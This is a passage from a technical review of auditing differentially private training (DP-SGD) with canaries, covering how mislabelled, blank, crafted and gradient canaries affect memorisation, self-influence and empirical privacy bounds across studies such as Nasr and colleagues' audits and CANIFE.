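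For the same reason, this kind of clipping does not work well against accidental labelling errors. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) cites an earlier finding that clipping the parameter gradients does not effectively counteract wrong labels. The remedy it describes clips the gradient with respect to the predicted probabilities instead, which leaves likely labelling errors with small gradients, whereas DP-SGD leaves them with gradients of length C.

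### Measured gradients

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label and trained a small network without differential privacy. Partway through training, the mislabelled images together contributed about as much gradient length in every layer as the correctly labelled images, which outnumbered them nine to one. Maini and colleagues infer that one mislabelled image has a gradient about ten times as long as that of one correctly labelled image. This holds only if the gradients within each group cancel out to a similar degree.

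The two groups' average gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. The cosine between them was mostly below −0.75 while the network was learning the wrong labels. Some opposition is inevitable, because the total gradient approaches zero as training settles, so the two groups' contributions must nearly cancel.

The link with clipping also appears in zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients from changes in the loss, without backpropagation. In *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), examples with deliberately wrong labels exceeded the clipping threshold significantly more often than clean ones. A wrong label stands out only if the model can learn the right answer from the other examples, and the two groups behaved alike once half of the training labels were wrong.

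*Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) tracked the gradient lengths of ordinary examples during DP-SGD and used them to calculate a separate ε for each one. On CIFAR-10, these values ranged from 1.0 to the worst case of 7.8, with a median of 6.7, and about 35% of the images reached the worst case. On MNIST, which is much easier to learn, the median was 0.43 and only about 3% reached the worst case. On every dataset, the correlation between an example's ε and the logarithm of its final loss was above 0.9. A mislabelled example has a high loss for as long as the model has not learned its label, so by the same pattern its ε would be near the top of the range.

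*Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result by calculating how much each step of DP-SGD could reveal about each of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. On average, misclassified photographs had weaker protection than correctly classified ones, and the difference was greatest near the end of training. A mislabelled canary counts as misclassified until the model predicts its wrong label. But both of these DP-SGD studies measured ordinary examples, so they support the prediction for planted wrong labels only indirectly.

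If, as the CIFAR-10 figures indicate, a third of ordinary photographs already have gradients that reach the clipping limit, changing their labels can hardly increase the size of their clipped gradients. But ordinary photographs are usually hard to detect in a trained CIFAR-10 model, so a large gradient is not enough to make an example detectable.

### Blank images and other unusual inputs

A correctly labelled example can also have a large gradient if the model classifies it badly or if its activations are large. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) ranked CIFAR-10 photographs by gradient length in an untrained network and by ‖p − y‖ after ten passes through the data. The lowest-ranked photographs were typical views of their class, while the highest-ranked were blurrier, were taken from strange angles, or had unexpected backgrounds.

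A blank image belongs to no class, so the model's error on whatever label the auditor assigns can stay large. The gradient may still be small, because the gradient for the first layer's weights is the product of the error and the pixels. If every pixel is zero, those weights receive no gradient, and in a linear classifier without constant terms the entire gradient is zero. In a deep network, the constant terms still produce activations in later layers, and these may differ from the activations of any real photograph. A blank image can therefore have an unusual gradient direction even when its gradient is not especially large.

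Unusual inputs matter most when training makes little use of labels. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) recommends mislabelled examples as a good default canary, but found that images from outside the dataset were much more exposed than mislabelled ones when the defence was self-supervised learning. In that method, the model learns its main features from images alone. The gradient at that stage has no p − y term for the label, so a wrong label cannot make it larger.

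## When does a large gradient turn into memorisation that can be detected?

A gradient measures how strongly an example influences the model's update at one training step. An auditor who sees only the finished model can detect that influence only if it leaves a lasting change in the canary's score, and training on the rest of the data can reverse that change.

### Memorisation as a score gap

Memorisation of an example is its average score in models trained with it minus its average score in models trained without it. A multi-run audit compares the same two groups of models. In Feldman's definition for classifiers (*Does Learning Require Memorization?*, 2019), the average score is the probability that a model predicts the example's label. Averaged over a training set, memorisation then equals accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural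 Language Models* (2021) applies the same subtraction to text.

Privacy audits usually compare losses rather than predicted classes, because the loss can change even when the predicted class stays the same. If including a canary in training raises the probability of its wrong label from 0.1% to 1%, the model still predicts the true class, but the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6.

A wrong label can create a large difference in loss between a model that trained on an example and one that didn't. A model that never saw a particular cat photograph may already give "cat" a probability of 99%, because it learned what cats look like from thousands of other photographs. Training on the photograph can then lower its loss by at most 0.01. If the auditor labels the photograph "lorry", a model that never saw it may have a loss of 6.9, and training on it could in principle remove nearly all of that loss. The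 model can't learn from the rest of the data that this photograph is labelled "lorry", so a model that has learned the label must have trained on the canary.

The gap in loss between models trained with and without an example shrinks when the training data contains similar examples. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 copies of a small language model on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Including a unique record lowered the loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with only 0.50 for records with four near-duplicates, each with one token of the answer changed. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely, with an average overlap score of 0.36 compared with 0.07 for unique records. A model may therefore still reveal a text even when including one particular copy of it made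 little difference to the loss.

### An exact small model

Least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data, shows how much of the available room a canary uses. The model predicts the number θᵀx for an input x, where θ is its vector of parameters, and its loss on an example with label y is ½(θᵀx − y)². Training finds the θ with the lowest total loss. The effect of adding a canary depends on two numbers:

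- The residual r = θᵀx − y is the error on the canary of a model trained without it.
- The leverage a = xᵀK⁻¹x measures how unusual the canary's input is. K is the sum of the matrices xxᵀ over all the other training examples, and a is large if few of their inputs point in a similar direction.

Including the canary moves the minimum to new parameters θ′, where the canary has a residual r′. At θ′, the gradient of the other examples' total loss is K(θ′ − θ), and the canary's own gradient is r′x. These must cancel at a minimum, so θ′ − θ = −r′K⁻¹x. Multiplying both sides by xᵀ gives r′ − r = −ar′, and therefore

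r′ = r/(1 + a).

Dagréou and colleagues derive the same update from a formula for inverting matrices and use it to study how canaries affect one another. The loss gap is ½r²(1 − 1/(1 + a)²).

For example, suppose that k training examples share the canary's input, which has length 1, and that all other inputs are perpendicular to it. The k examples are labelled +1 and the canary is labelled −1. A model trained without the canary predicts +1, so r = 2, and the leverage is 1/k. With the canary, the model predicts the average of the k + 1 labels. If k = 100, the prediction drops only to 0.98, but if k = 1, it drops to 0. The table also includes an unusual input whose label is nearly right.

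| Canary | r | a | Residual after training on it | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, common input | 2 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.04 |
| Wrong label, unusual input | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Nearly right label, unusual input | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The two wrong-label canaries start with gradients of the same length, because that length is the residual times the length of the input. But the loss gap is 38 times wider for the canary with the unusual input. To be detectable, a canary needs both a large residual, which comes from the wrong label, and high leverage, which comes from the unusual input.

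### Self-influence

Self-influence extends this calculation to other models. Dagréou and colleagues approximate the change in a canary's score caused by including it as

gᵀH⁻¹g / n.

Here g is the gradient of the canary's loss at the trained parameters, n is the number of training examples, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by H⁻¹ enlarges the parts of g that lie in nearly flat directions, where the other data barely constrain the parameters, and shrinks the parts in sharply curved directions. Two gradients of equal length can therefore have very different self-influence. A wrong label makes g longer through the error p − y, but self-influence depends just as much on the direction of g.

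In least squares, the formula gives r²a when g and H come from the model trained without the canary. For the wrong label on a common input, this is 0.040, close to the exact gap of 0.039. For the unusual input, it is 4, which exceeds both the exact gap of 1.5 and the canary's initial loss of 2. Taking g and H from the model trained with the canary gives 0.5 instead. The formula extrapolates from a tiny change in the canary's weight, so it is least accurate for the canaries that change the model most.

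The usual derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Neither assumption holds for most neural networks. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that the formula may work poorly when training stops before the model has converged.

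An alternative, unrolled differentiation, follows the canary's effect through training. Each step multiplies the existing effect by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is now the Hessian for the current batch. If the canary is in the batch, the step also adds a contribution from its gradient. In a direction where η times the curvature is 0.01, an effect shrinks by 1% per step, so less than 1% of it is left after 500 steps, while in a flat direction it doesn't shrink. If the canary keeps appearing in batches, the new contributions eventually balance the shrinkage, and with a constant g and H the accumulated effect settles at H⁻¹g/n, the same expression as in self-influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this link for long training runs without assuming a single minimum, which may explain why the formula often works better than its assumptions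 suggest.

Self-influence identifies wrong labels in practice. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) gave 20% of the images in MNIST random wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence. A good method should rank the mislabelled images near the top, because training on them is what lowers the loss on their wrong labels. Their method and an older one based on gradient similarity did about equally well, and the classical formula found somewhat fewer.

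They also found that estimates from a single training run can be unreliable. Swapping the order of two images of the same digit greatly changed the estimated influence of one of them under three established methods. Panda and colleagues therefore measure influence as the μ of a test that distinguishes training with the example from training without it, which measures the gap in scores relative to their random variation.

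Two canaries with the same average gap can also differ in how often an auditor can detect them. Training on one canary might lower its loss slightly in every run, while training on another might lower its loss ten times as much, but only in one run out of ten. If scores vary little otherwise, the auditor can detect the first canary almost every time but the second in only about 10% of the runs that include it.

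### Why models memorise at all

Learning a wrong label does not help a model classify new data, but Feldman argues that good training methods cannot avoid it without becoming less accurate overall. He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail of them are rare. Many of the rare ones appear exactly once in a dataset.

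If the model can't work out the label of such an example from the rest of the data, memorising it helps when its subpopulation makes up roughly 1/n of all data, because new examples from that subpopulation will turn up. Memorising doesn't help when the example is a one-off outlier or a labelling error. A learning algorithm that has seen only one example from a subpopulation can't distinguish these cases, so it has to memorise all such examples to benefit from some. Feldman calculated how much the error rises without memorisation for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i). About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and an algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

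Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of standard image collections. For about 32% of the images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, training on an image raised the probability that a network would label it correctly by at least 0.3. The images for which this increase was close to 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing that 32% from the training data lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random 32%. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, they also removed the memorised images that had most helped the networks with particular test images. Accuracy on those test images fell from 72% to 45%.

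These results support the claim that memorising rare examples is useful, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that it also lets models combine features from different rare examples. However, the results don't separate the useful examples from the errors. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, notes that both have high self-influence, but that only the useful ones also improve predictions on other data.

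A typical mislabelled canary fits this account imperfectly. A randomly chosen cat photograph probably belongs to a common subpopulation, so a model could infer the right label from the other cats. Feldman says that memorisation is unnecessary in that case and may even do harm. He argues that it happens anyway because benchmark datasets contain few wrong labels, mostly on atypical images, so researchers have tuned their training methods to memorise aggressively.

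### Perfect detection without privacy

Dagréou and colleagues measured this effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10 without differential privacy. They included each canary with probability one half and trained for 50 passes through the data, without randomly altering the images or averaging the weights. At an FPR of 5%, they detected every included mislabelled canary in all 15 runs. When ordinary photographs were the canaries, the TPR was 6%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. They drew both kinds of canary at random from the same dataset, so the labels account for the difference.

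A wrong label on a common input, which the least-squares example suggested would be hard to detect, can be easier to detect in a model with more parameters, because leverage depends on the model as well as on the data. In least squares, the average of a/(1 + a) over the training set equals the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 500 parameters and 50,000 examples, the average is 0.01, so changing the label of a typical example barely changes the model's prediction for it. As the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, the average approaches 1 and the model can fit almost any label. Image classifiers usually have far more parameters than CIFAR-10 has images, so they can learn one wrong label and still classify similar photographs correctly.

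The comparison with least squares is limited because a deep network also learns the features its last layer uses. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on thousands of random subsets. They found only 38 images with a memorisation score above 0.25, while retraining whole networks had produced 18,099. The frozen layers had already trained on every image and placed the memorised ones close to others of the same class, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training made little difference. An auditor who calculates leverage from the last layer of a finished network can therefore miss most of the memorisation.

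### What weakens memorisation

Dagréou and colleagues used data augmentation and weight averaging in their main experiments to avoid perfect scores. With both, the TPR for mislabelled canaries fell to 22%, although training for 20 passes instead of 50 probably contributed.

Augmentation randomly crops and flips each image every time the model trains on it. The model rarely trains on exactly the same version of a canary twice, so it has to learn the wrong label for a range of similar images. This is harder than learning one pattern of pixels, and more likely to conflict with correctly labelled photographs. Weight averaging replaces the final parameters with an average over recent ones. The average includes parameters from before the model had fully learned the canary's label, and it smooths out the jump after each update containing the canary. It also reduces random variation in the scores,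 so it may not always make detection harder.

Penalties on large parameters have a similar effect. In least squares, a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² replaces K with K + λI, which lowers the leverage of every input. The formula r/(1 + a) still holds, so the canary keeps more of its residual. Restricting which parameters can change may also prevent learning. Mitchell and colleagues caution that a language model may not be able to learn very unusual text if developers train only a small set of added parameters.

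Differential privacy limits memorisation directly, because its limit on the TPR also applies to how often the model predicts the canary's label. Suppose models trained without the canary predict its wrong label 0.1% of the time. With ε = 4 and a negligible δ, models trained with the canary can predict that label at most 5.5% of the time. Almost all of them will still predict a different label, and the canary's gradient will stay large. At ε = 8 the guarantee no longer prevents the model from learning the wrong label, though the noise added during training may still do so.

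The canary that shares its input with 100 correctly labelled examples shows how clipping and noise do this. Suppose DP-SGD trains the least-squares model with C = 1, σ = 4, a learning rate of 0.1 and every example in every batch. Clipping reduces the length of the canary's gradient from almost 2 to 1. The other 100 examples balance the clipped gradient once each has a residual of 0.01, so the prediction settles near 0.99, compared with 0.98 without clipping. The noise makes the prediction fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.009, which is nearly as large as the canary's shift of 0.01. Someone who sees only the final model therefore gets a μ of about 1.1, however long the training lasts.

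The canary's clipped gradient has length C at every step of this run because the model never learns the label. An ordinary photograph can likewise have a large gradient throughout private training and still be hard to detect, because the model fits it badly whether or not it was in the data. But an auditor who sees every update gets new evidence from the canary's gradient at each step, even if the other examples soon cancel its effect on the model. After 1,000 steps, the updates in this example would give that auditor a μ of 7.9.

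## Which canaries reach the theoretical limit when the auditor sees every training step?

With the right canary, an auditor who sees every noisy update can come very close to the situation that the privacy proof assumes.

### The dot-product test

At each step, the auditor takes the dot product of the noisy gradient sum and the canary's gradient, which measures how far the update goes in the canary's direction. Suppose the canary's gradient has length C, and write it as Cu, where u is a vector of length 1. Dividing the dot product by C² gives the score

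b + (1/C) · Σ⟨gᵢ, u⟩ + σZ.

Here b is 1 if the batch contains the canary and 0 if it doesn't, the gᵢ are the other clipped gradients in the batch, and Z is a standard normal variable. The middle term, the background, is what the other examples contribute in the canary's direction. If their gradients are all orthogonal (at right angles) to that direction, the background is zero. The score is then a draw from N(1, σ²) when the canary is in the batch and from N(0, σ²) when it isn't.

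The proof covers this case. The auditor needs only one number per step, because DP-SGD adds independent noise of the same size in every direction, so the noise at right angles to u carries no information about the canary. The means of the two distributions are 1/σ noise standard deviations apart, so one step has a μ of 1/σ.

In their 2023 audit, Nasr and colleagues sampled two batches at each step, added the canary to one, and scored both noisy sums. This takes two training runs instead of thousands.

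### From one step to the whole run

If the canary is in every batch, T steps give a total μ of √T/σ. In real training the canary is in each batch only with probability q, and the auditor doesn't know which batches contain it. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, work out what happens when the auditor simply adds up all the scores. The canary shifts the sum by qT on average, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about σ√T, so

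μ ≈ q√T/σ.

Their own training run had 2,500 steps, q = 8.2% and σ = 2.62, for a theoretical ε of 8. A canary in every batch would have a μ of 19. With random sampling, μ is only about 1.56, which converts to an ε of about 7.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The result is slightly below 8 because the formula is a Gaussian approximation. An auditor who knew which 205 or so batches contained the canary could ignore the others, which would raise μ to about 5.5. Much of the privacy in this run therefore comes from hiding which batches contain the canary.

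Sampling also makes each step harder to audit. Modi and colleagues prove that for q = ½ and σ = 1, no single value of μ describes the trade-off curve. Pradhan and colleagues found that audits became weaker as q decreased, and *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports the same result.

Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by putting the canary in every batch. They obtained a lower bound for one step, worked out which noise level would produce it, and used standard privacy accounting to calculate the ε for the full run at the real sampling rate. This makes better use of the data, but it assumes that the training code samples batches correctly, so the audit would probably miss an error in the sampling.

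### Why direction matters as well as length

A canary's gradient can have length C and still be hard to detect if other gradients point partly in the same direction. The auditor can subtract the average contribution of those gradients, but their random variation from batch to batch remains and acts as extra noise.

The table shows the effect for the run described above, with 50,000 training examples and an average batch of 4,096. It assumes that every other gradient has length C and makes the same angle with the canary's gradient.

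| Cosine between the canary's gradient and each other gradient | μ for one step that includes the canary | Approximate ε for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 7.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 2.5 |

A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, nearly a right angle. It still reduces ε by about two thirds, because there is a small overlap with each of the thousands of examples in the batch.

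### The Dirac canary

An auditor who can insert gradients directly can easily satisfy both conditions with a Dirac canary, a gradient that equals C in one coordinate and zero in all others. Its length is exactly C, and the background is whatever the other gradients contain in that coordinate. A gradient of length C spread evenly over a million parameters contributes only C/1,000 to that coordinate.

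Nasr and colleagues compared three canaries of the same length. The Dirac canary did slightly better than a constant canary, which has the same value in every coordinate, and a random canary, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The small difference is unsurprising, because two random directions in a million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.001. Moving the Dirac canary to a new coordinate at every step made little difference.

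Agrawal and colleagues tested whether the background is negligible. They compared the scores of Dirac canaries left out of training with 500 simulations containing only the privacy noise. The distributions matched except in the extreme tails, where there were few scores. Dirac canaries on different coordinates also don't disturb one another, as *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out, so an auditor can insert many at once.

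### From a worst-case dataset to ordinary photographs

The first white-box audits came close to the theoretical ε only with an artificial dataset. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues let the attacker watch the first steps of training and pick the parameters that moved least. The attacker then inserted a gradient of length C, spread over those parameters with alternating signs, and looked for the same pattern in later updates. With ordinary training data and a theoretical ε of 1, this attack gave a lower bound of 0.3 on ε, and the gap widened as the theoretical ε increased.

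They then nearly eliminated the gradients of the ordinary examples by using random images labelled with the untrained network's own predictions. They also set the learning rate to zero so that the noise could not change the network. The lower bound on ε rose to 3.6, compared with a theoretical value of 4. They concluded that the gradients of ordinary examples act as "intrinsic noise", which might make training on real data more private than the proof guarantees.

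The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues ruled out this hope for an attacker who can insert gradients. On CIFAR-10 with a theoretical ε of 8, the 2021 attack had given a bound below 1. The 2023 audit gave the bounds of 5.80 and 7.09 mentioned earlier, using a network with a test accuracy of about 79%. Results were similar for other data and models with the same theoretical ε.

| Training data and model | Empirical ε, Clopper-Pearson | Empirical ε, Bayesian |
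|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet (a large image network) | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 6.12 | 7.12 |
| Shopping records, fully connected network | 6.40 | 6.94 |
| Random pixels and labels, Wide ResNet | 7.14 | 7.12 |

On CIFAR-10 with the Wide ResNet, the Bayesian method also came close to other theoretical values of ε, giving 0.95 for 1, 3.73 for 4 and 13.95 for 16.

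The data had little influence because a Dirac canary doesn't come from the data. The improvement over the 2021 attack, which made only one guess per training run, came partly from the Gaussian-style trade-off curve and partly from using each step as an observation.

### How much of the remaining gap is chance?

Even a perfect canary would have given an ε below 8 in this audit. The network trained for 2,500 steps with batches of 4,096, as in the run by Agrawal and colleagues, so the two groups of scores should be about 0.38 standard deviations apart. With 2,500 scores in each group, the lower bound on that separation from the Clopper-Pearson limits is typically only 0.28, which gives an ε slightly above 5 for the full run.

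The reported 5.80 is somewhat higher, perhaps because of how Nasr and colleagues chose the threshold. The 5.38 that Dorseuil and colleagues obtained with a valid threshold is about what this calculation predicts. The gap between 5.38 and 8 therefore does not indicate a weak canary or extra privacy.

Small values of ε are much harder to confirm. For a theoretical ε of 1, the same training run needs a σ of about 15, which puts the two groups only 0.07 standard deviations apart. The allowance for chance is larger, at about 0.10, so two training runs will usually prove nothing. This is why the valid bound in the repeated audit was only 0.04. The auditor would need more than 50 times as many scores to reduce the allowance to a fifth of the separation.

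Agrawal and colleagues reduced this loss by fitting normal distributions to the scores instead of counting how many exceed a threshold. With 5,000 Dirac canaries in a single run, they obtained an empirical ε of 6.65 for a theoretical ε of 8. Their 95% confidence depends on the scores being normally distributed. They support this assumption by calculating how quickly the sum of 2,500 scores approaches a normal distribution.

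### When the canary has to be an example

These results apply to attackers who can insert any gradient. Modi and colleagues point out that a developer who computes the gradients and doesn't publish intermediate models can rule out such attackers. The auditor has to plant an example rather than a gradient to learn what a real record might reveal.

Seeing every update helps little if the auditor looks only at the canary's loss. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues planted an adversarial image, altered to confuse the model, and computed its loss after every step. The lower bounds on ε were only slightly higher than those from the final model alone. Crafting a new example at each step helped more, but on shopping records with a theoretical ε of 2, the bound rose only from 0.25 to 0.37.

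The 2023 audit instead used the dot product and crafted an input whose gradient is nearly orthogonal to the other examples' gradients.

1. Take a separate set of examples from the same distribution as the training data, and compute their average gradient at the current parameters.
2. Pick an ordinary example and compute the cosine between its gradient and this average.
3. Adjust the example's pixels by gradient descent to bring the cosine closer to zero, leaving the label unchanged.

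The separate set is necessary because an attacker under differential privacy never sees the training examples' gradients without noise.

On CIFAR-10 with the Wide ResNet, Nasr and colleagues found that this crafted input gave significantly higher bounds than a test photograph with a random wrong label, a blank image or an adversarial image. A wrong label makes the gradient long but doesn't make it orthogonal to the training examples' gradients. The mislabelled photograph contains the same kinds of shapes and textures as the training data, so its gradient can point partly in the same direction as theirs or partly in the opposite one.

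With crafted inputs, the audit was nearly tight on the Wide ResNet for theoretical values below 10, whatever the dataset. On the small convolutional network, it fell well short of the theoretical values for CIFAR-10. The model matters more for crafted inputs than for Dirac canaries because it determines which gradients an input can produce.

### Why the first 250 steps leaked more

Nasr and colleagues based these results for crafted inputs on only the first 250 of 2,500 training steps, and they got a lower bound when they used all the steps. An attacker can't lose information by seeing more updates, so the average leakage per step must have been lower over the full run. An ε for all 2,500 steps calculated from the first 250 is accurate only if the canary keeps leaking at its early rate. The nearly tight figures are therefore too high for a crafted input that stays in training to the end.

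They left the cause open. The gradients may have become too short. The crafting method controls only the gradient's direction and keeps the example's original label. As the model improves, it may classify even the altered image correctly, and the gradient could then shrink below C. This would fit their finding that the decline did not occur when the training data were random pixels with random labels, which the model cannot learn to classify in general. A wrong label would help keep the gradient long in the later steps, but nobody seems to have tested a crafted input with a wrong label in this audit.

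### CANIFE

Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022), in *CANIFE*, control both length and direction. Their method is for federated learning, where the privacy guarantee covers all the data of one participant, or client. The attacker is a dishonest client whose only training example is the canary. This client can't alter gradients directly, but can design the example. To do so, the client imitates other participants using public data, computes their clipped updates uᵢ, and searches for an example z that minimises

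Σ⟨uᵢ, ∇ℓ(z)⟩² + max(C − ‖∇ℓ(z)‖, 0)².

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the canary's gradient. The first term penalises overlap with each client's update, and the second penalises a gradient shorter than C. For images, the client adjusts the pixels. Text consists of separate symbols that can't change gradually, so the client adjusts the probability of each symbol at each position.

The first term penalises overlap with individual updates, whereas the method of Nasr and colleagues uses only the average update. A gradient can be orthogonal to the average and still overlap with individual updates, because positive and negative overlaps cancel on average. They don't cancel in every batch, so they add random variation to the background. When Maddock and colleagues penalised only the overlap with the average, their attack became less accurate and more sensitive to the number of public examples.

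With the clipping threshold C set to 1, aiming for a canary gradient longer than about 50 made the attack considerably worse. Clipping removes the extra length, and searching for it produces a gradient that overlaps more with the other updates.

In a simple test, each client held one CIFAR-10 photograph and 64 clients took part in each round. Without privacy noise, the scores in each group had a standard deviation of 0.006, so there was almost no background variation. In another model, trained with σ = 0.423, the standard deviation was 0.478, which reduces the μ for one round from about 2.4 to 2.1. The crafted photograph was therefore nearly as detectable as an ideal gradient canary.

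The gap was much larger on more realistic federated tasks. Maddock and colleagues paused training at regular intervals and ran 100 trial rounds, including the canary in about half of them. On photographs of celebrities, short social-media posts and lines from Shakespeare, the empirical ε for one round was between a fifth and a quarter of the theoretical value. For the celebrity photographs, combining these estimates over the whole run gave an ε of about 6, compared with a theoretical 50.

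Maddock and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits on a realistic attacker, who must use examples and doesn't know the other clients' data. But part of the gap probably comes from their use of the direct formula to calculate ε, which usually gives a smaller bound than the Gaussian formula. With 100 trials, the direct formula also can't give an ε above 3.89 for one round. Auditing the same canaries with the Gaussian formula and more trials would show how much of the gap comes from the calculation.

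The timing also differed from what Nasr and colleagues found. On the social-media posts, the empirical ε for one round was low at first, rose during the first pass through the data, and then stayed roughly constant. The search for a canary was less reliable in the early rounds, which may explain the low initial values. The second term in the formula may explain why the leakage did not decline later, because the client designs a new canary for each test and can restore its gradient to length C.

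## How much can a canary reveal when only the final model is visible?

An auditor who sees only the final model gets one measurement of the canary, usually its loss, rather than the one per step available to an auditor who sees every update. By then, later steps have added more noise, and the other examples may have counteracted the canary's effect on the model.

### What the final model keeps

Suppose the canary is in every batch and its gradient always has length C and the same direction. Measured in units of the canary's push, each step moves the model by 1, plus noise with standard deviation σ. Let r be the fraction of an earlier shift that survives each later step, because the other examples undo the rest. After many steps, the canary has shifted the model by 1/(1 − r). The noise shrinks at the same rate and has a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − r²). Dividing the shift by the noise gives

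μ = (1/σ) · √((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

An auditor who sees T updates has a μ of √T/σ, so the final model provides as much evidence as seeing (1 + r)/(1 − r) updates.

| Share of a shift that the other examples undo per step | Evidence left in the final model |
|---|---|
| None | As much as all T updates |
| 0.1% | At most about 2,000 updates' worth |
| 1% | At most about 200 updates' worth |
| 10% | At most about 19 updates' worth |

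In the first row, hiding the updates adds no privacy protection. The last row is close to the earlier least-squares example, where μ was 1.1 for the final model and 7.9 for the 1,000 updates.

Several proofs confirm that the evidence levels off in this way for convex models. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues explain in *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2025) that, for these models, the privacy loss from releasing only the final model approaches a constant as training continues, while the standard calculation gives a bound that keeps rising. The proofs need strong assumptions about the loss function that deep networks don't satisfy.

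The formula also overstates how much a real auditor can learn. A canary's gradient changes direction during training, so its final loss may respond only weakly to its effect on early updates. And if the canary enters batches at random, the auditor can't check each step separately to find the ones that included it.

### One loss per model

In their 2023 audit, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, at a theoretical ε of 8. The canary was a blank or mislabelled image, the two strongest kinds they had tried. They left out the crafted inputs that had worked well when the auditor could see every update, because they saw no simple way to adapt them for use when only the final model is visible. They scored each finished model by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability it gives to the canary's label.

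With only the final model visible, the empirical ε for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 was about 1.6 using Bayesian intervals, compared with 7.09 when the audit used a gradient canary and had access to every update. The empirical ε was much lower for a small convolutional network and for shopping records. On random pixels with random labels, the audit produced no useful result.

Nasr and colleagues point out that the Wide ResNet was also the most accurate model, classifying over 70% of test images correctly, while the small network and the shopping model got fewer than half right. A wrong label stands out less in a model that has not learned the right one, and on random data no label is more wrong than any other. This explanation fits the results, but four combinations of data and model are too few to establish it.

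Hidden updates may not explain the whole drop from 8 to 1.6. The canary entered batches at random in this test. With random sampling, the theoretical trade-off curve allows an attacker more success at moderate false positive rates than Nasr and colleagues could achieve even in a simple simulation. They could not separate this effect from that of hiding the updates.

### Clipping without noise

Another experiment shows what hides the canary's effect on the final model. Nasr and colleagues trained the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with clipped gradients but no added noise, again using 1,000 models in each group.

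| Clipping norm C | Empirical ε |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.4 |
| 1 | 26.8 |
| 10 | 41.0 |
| Highest measurable | 44.0 |

Such models have no differential privacy guarantee, whatever their clipping norm. The exact figures mean little because the conversion to ε uses a curve for noisy training, but they show that the auditor could separate the two groups of models almost perfectly. The canary's effect therefore survived all the later updates and was still visible in a single loss value. This effect is so hard to see in private training because of the noise.

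### Starting weights that expose the canary

The privacy proof holds for any starting weights, including ones that an attacker picks. To reduce the influence of the other examples, Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro first trained a network without differential privacy on half of the dataset, then started every private run on the other half from its weights. Because the network already classified similar images well, ordinary images had small gradients and barely moved the model, while a blank canary could still have a large gradient.

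On MNIST with a theoretical ε of 10, five passes of this preparation roughly halved the average clipped gradient at the first step, and the empirical ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48. The table gives averages over five audits, each with 100 models trained with the canary and 100 without. The last column shows the calculated result that a perfect canary would typically give with so few models and a threshold fixed in advance.

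| Theoretical ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, prepared start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, prepared start | Perfect canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 6.3 |

On MNIST, the prepared start gives the highest bound that 200 models can support, so the gap between 6.48 and 10 is not evidence of extra privacy. Some results exceed the limit in the last column, probably because Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the best threshold using the same scores they used to compute the bounds. Dorseuil and colleagues list this audit among those with this bias. Across the audits they re-analysed, valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller.

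On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the empirical ε still falls short of the theoretical bound, but with only 1,000 training records it rose to 6.95 on CIFAR-10 and 7.21 on MNIST. Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro adjusted the learning rate so that one record had the same influence per step in a small dataset as in a large one. With that adjustment, the other records in a smaller dataset counteract the canary less in total, so more of the canary's effect should remain in the final model.

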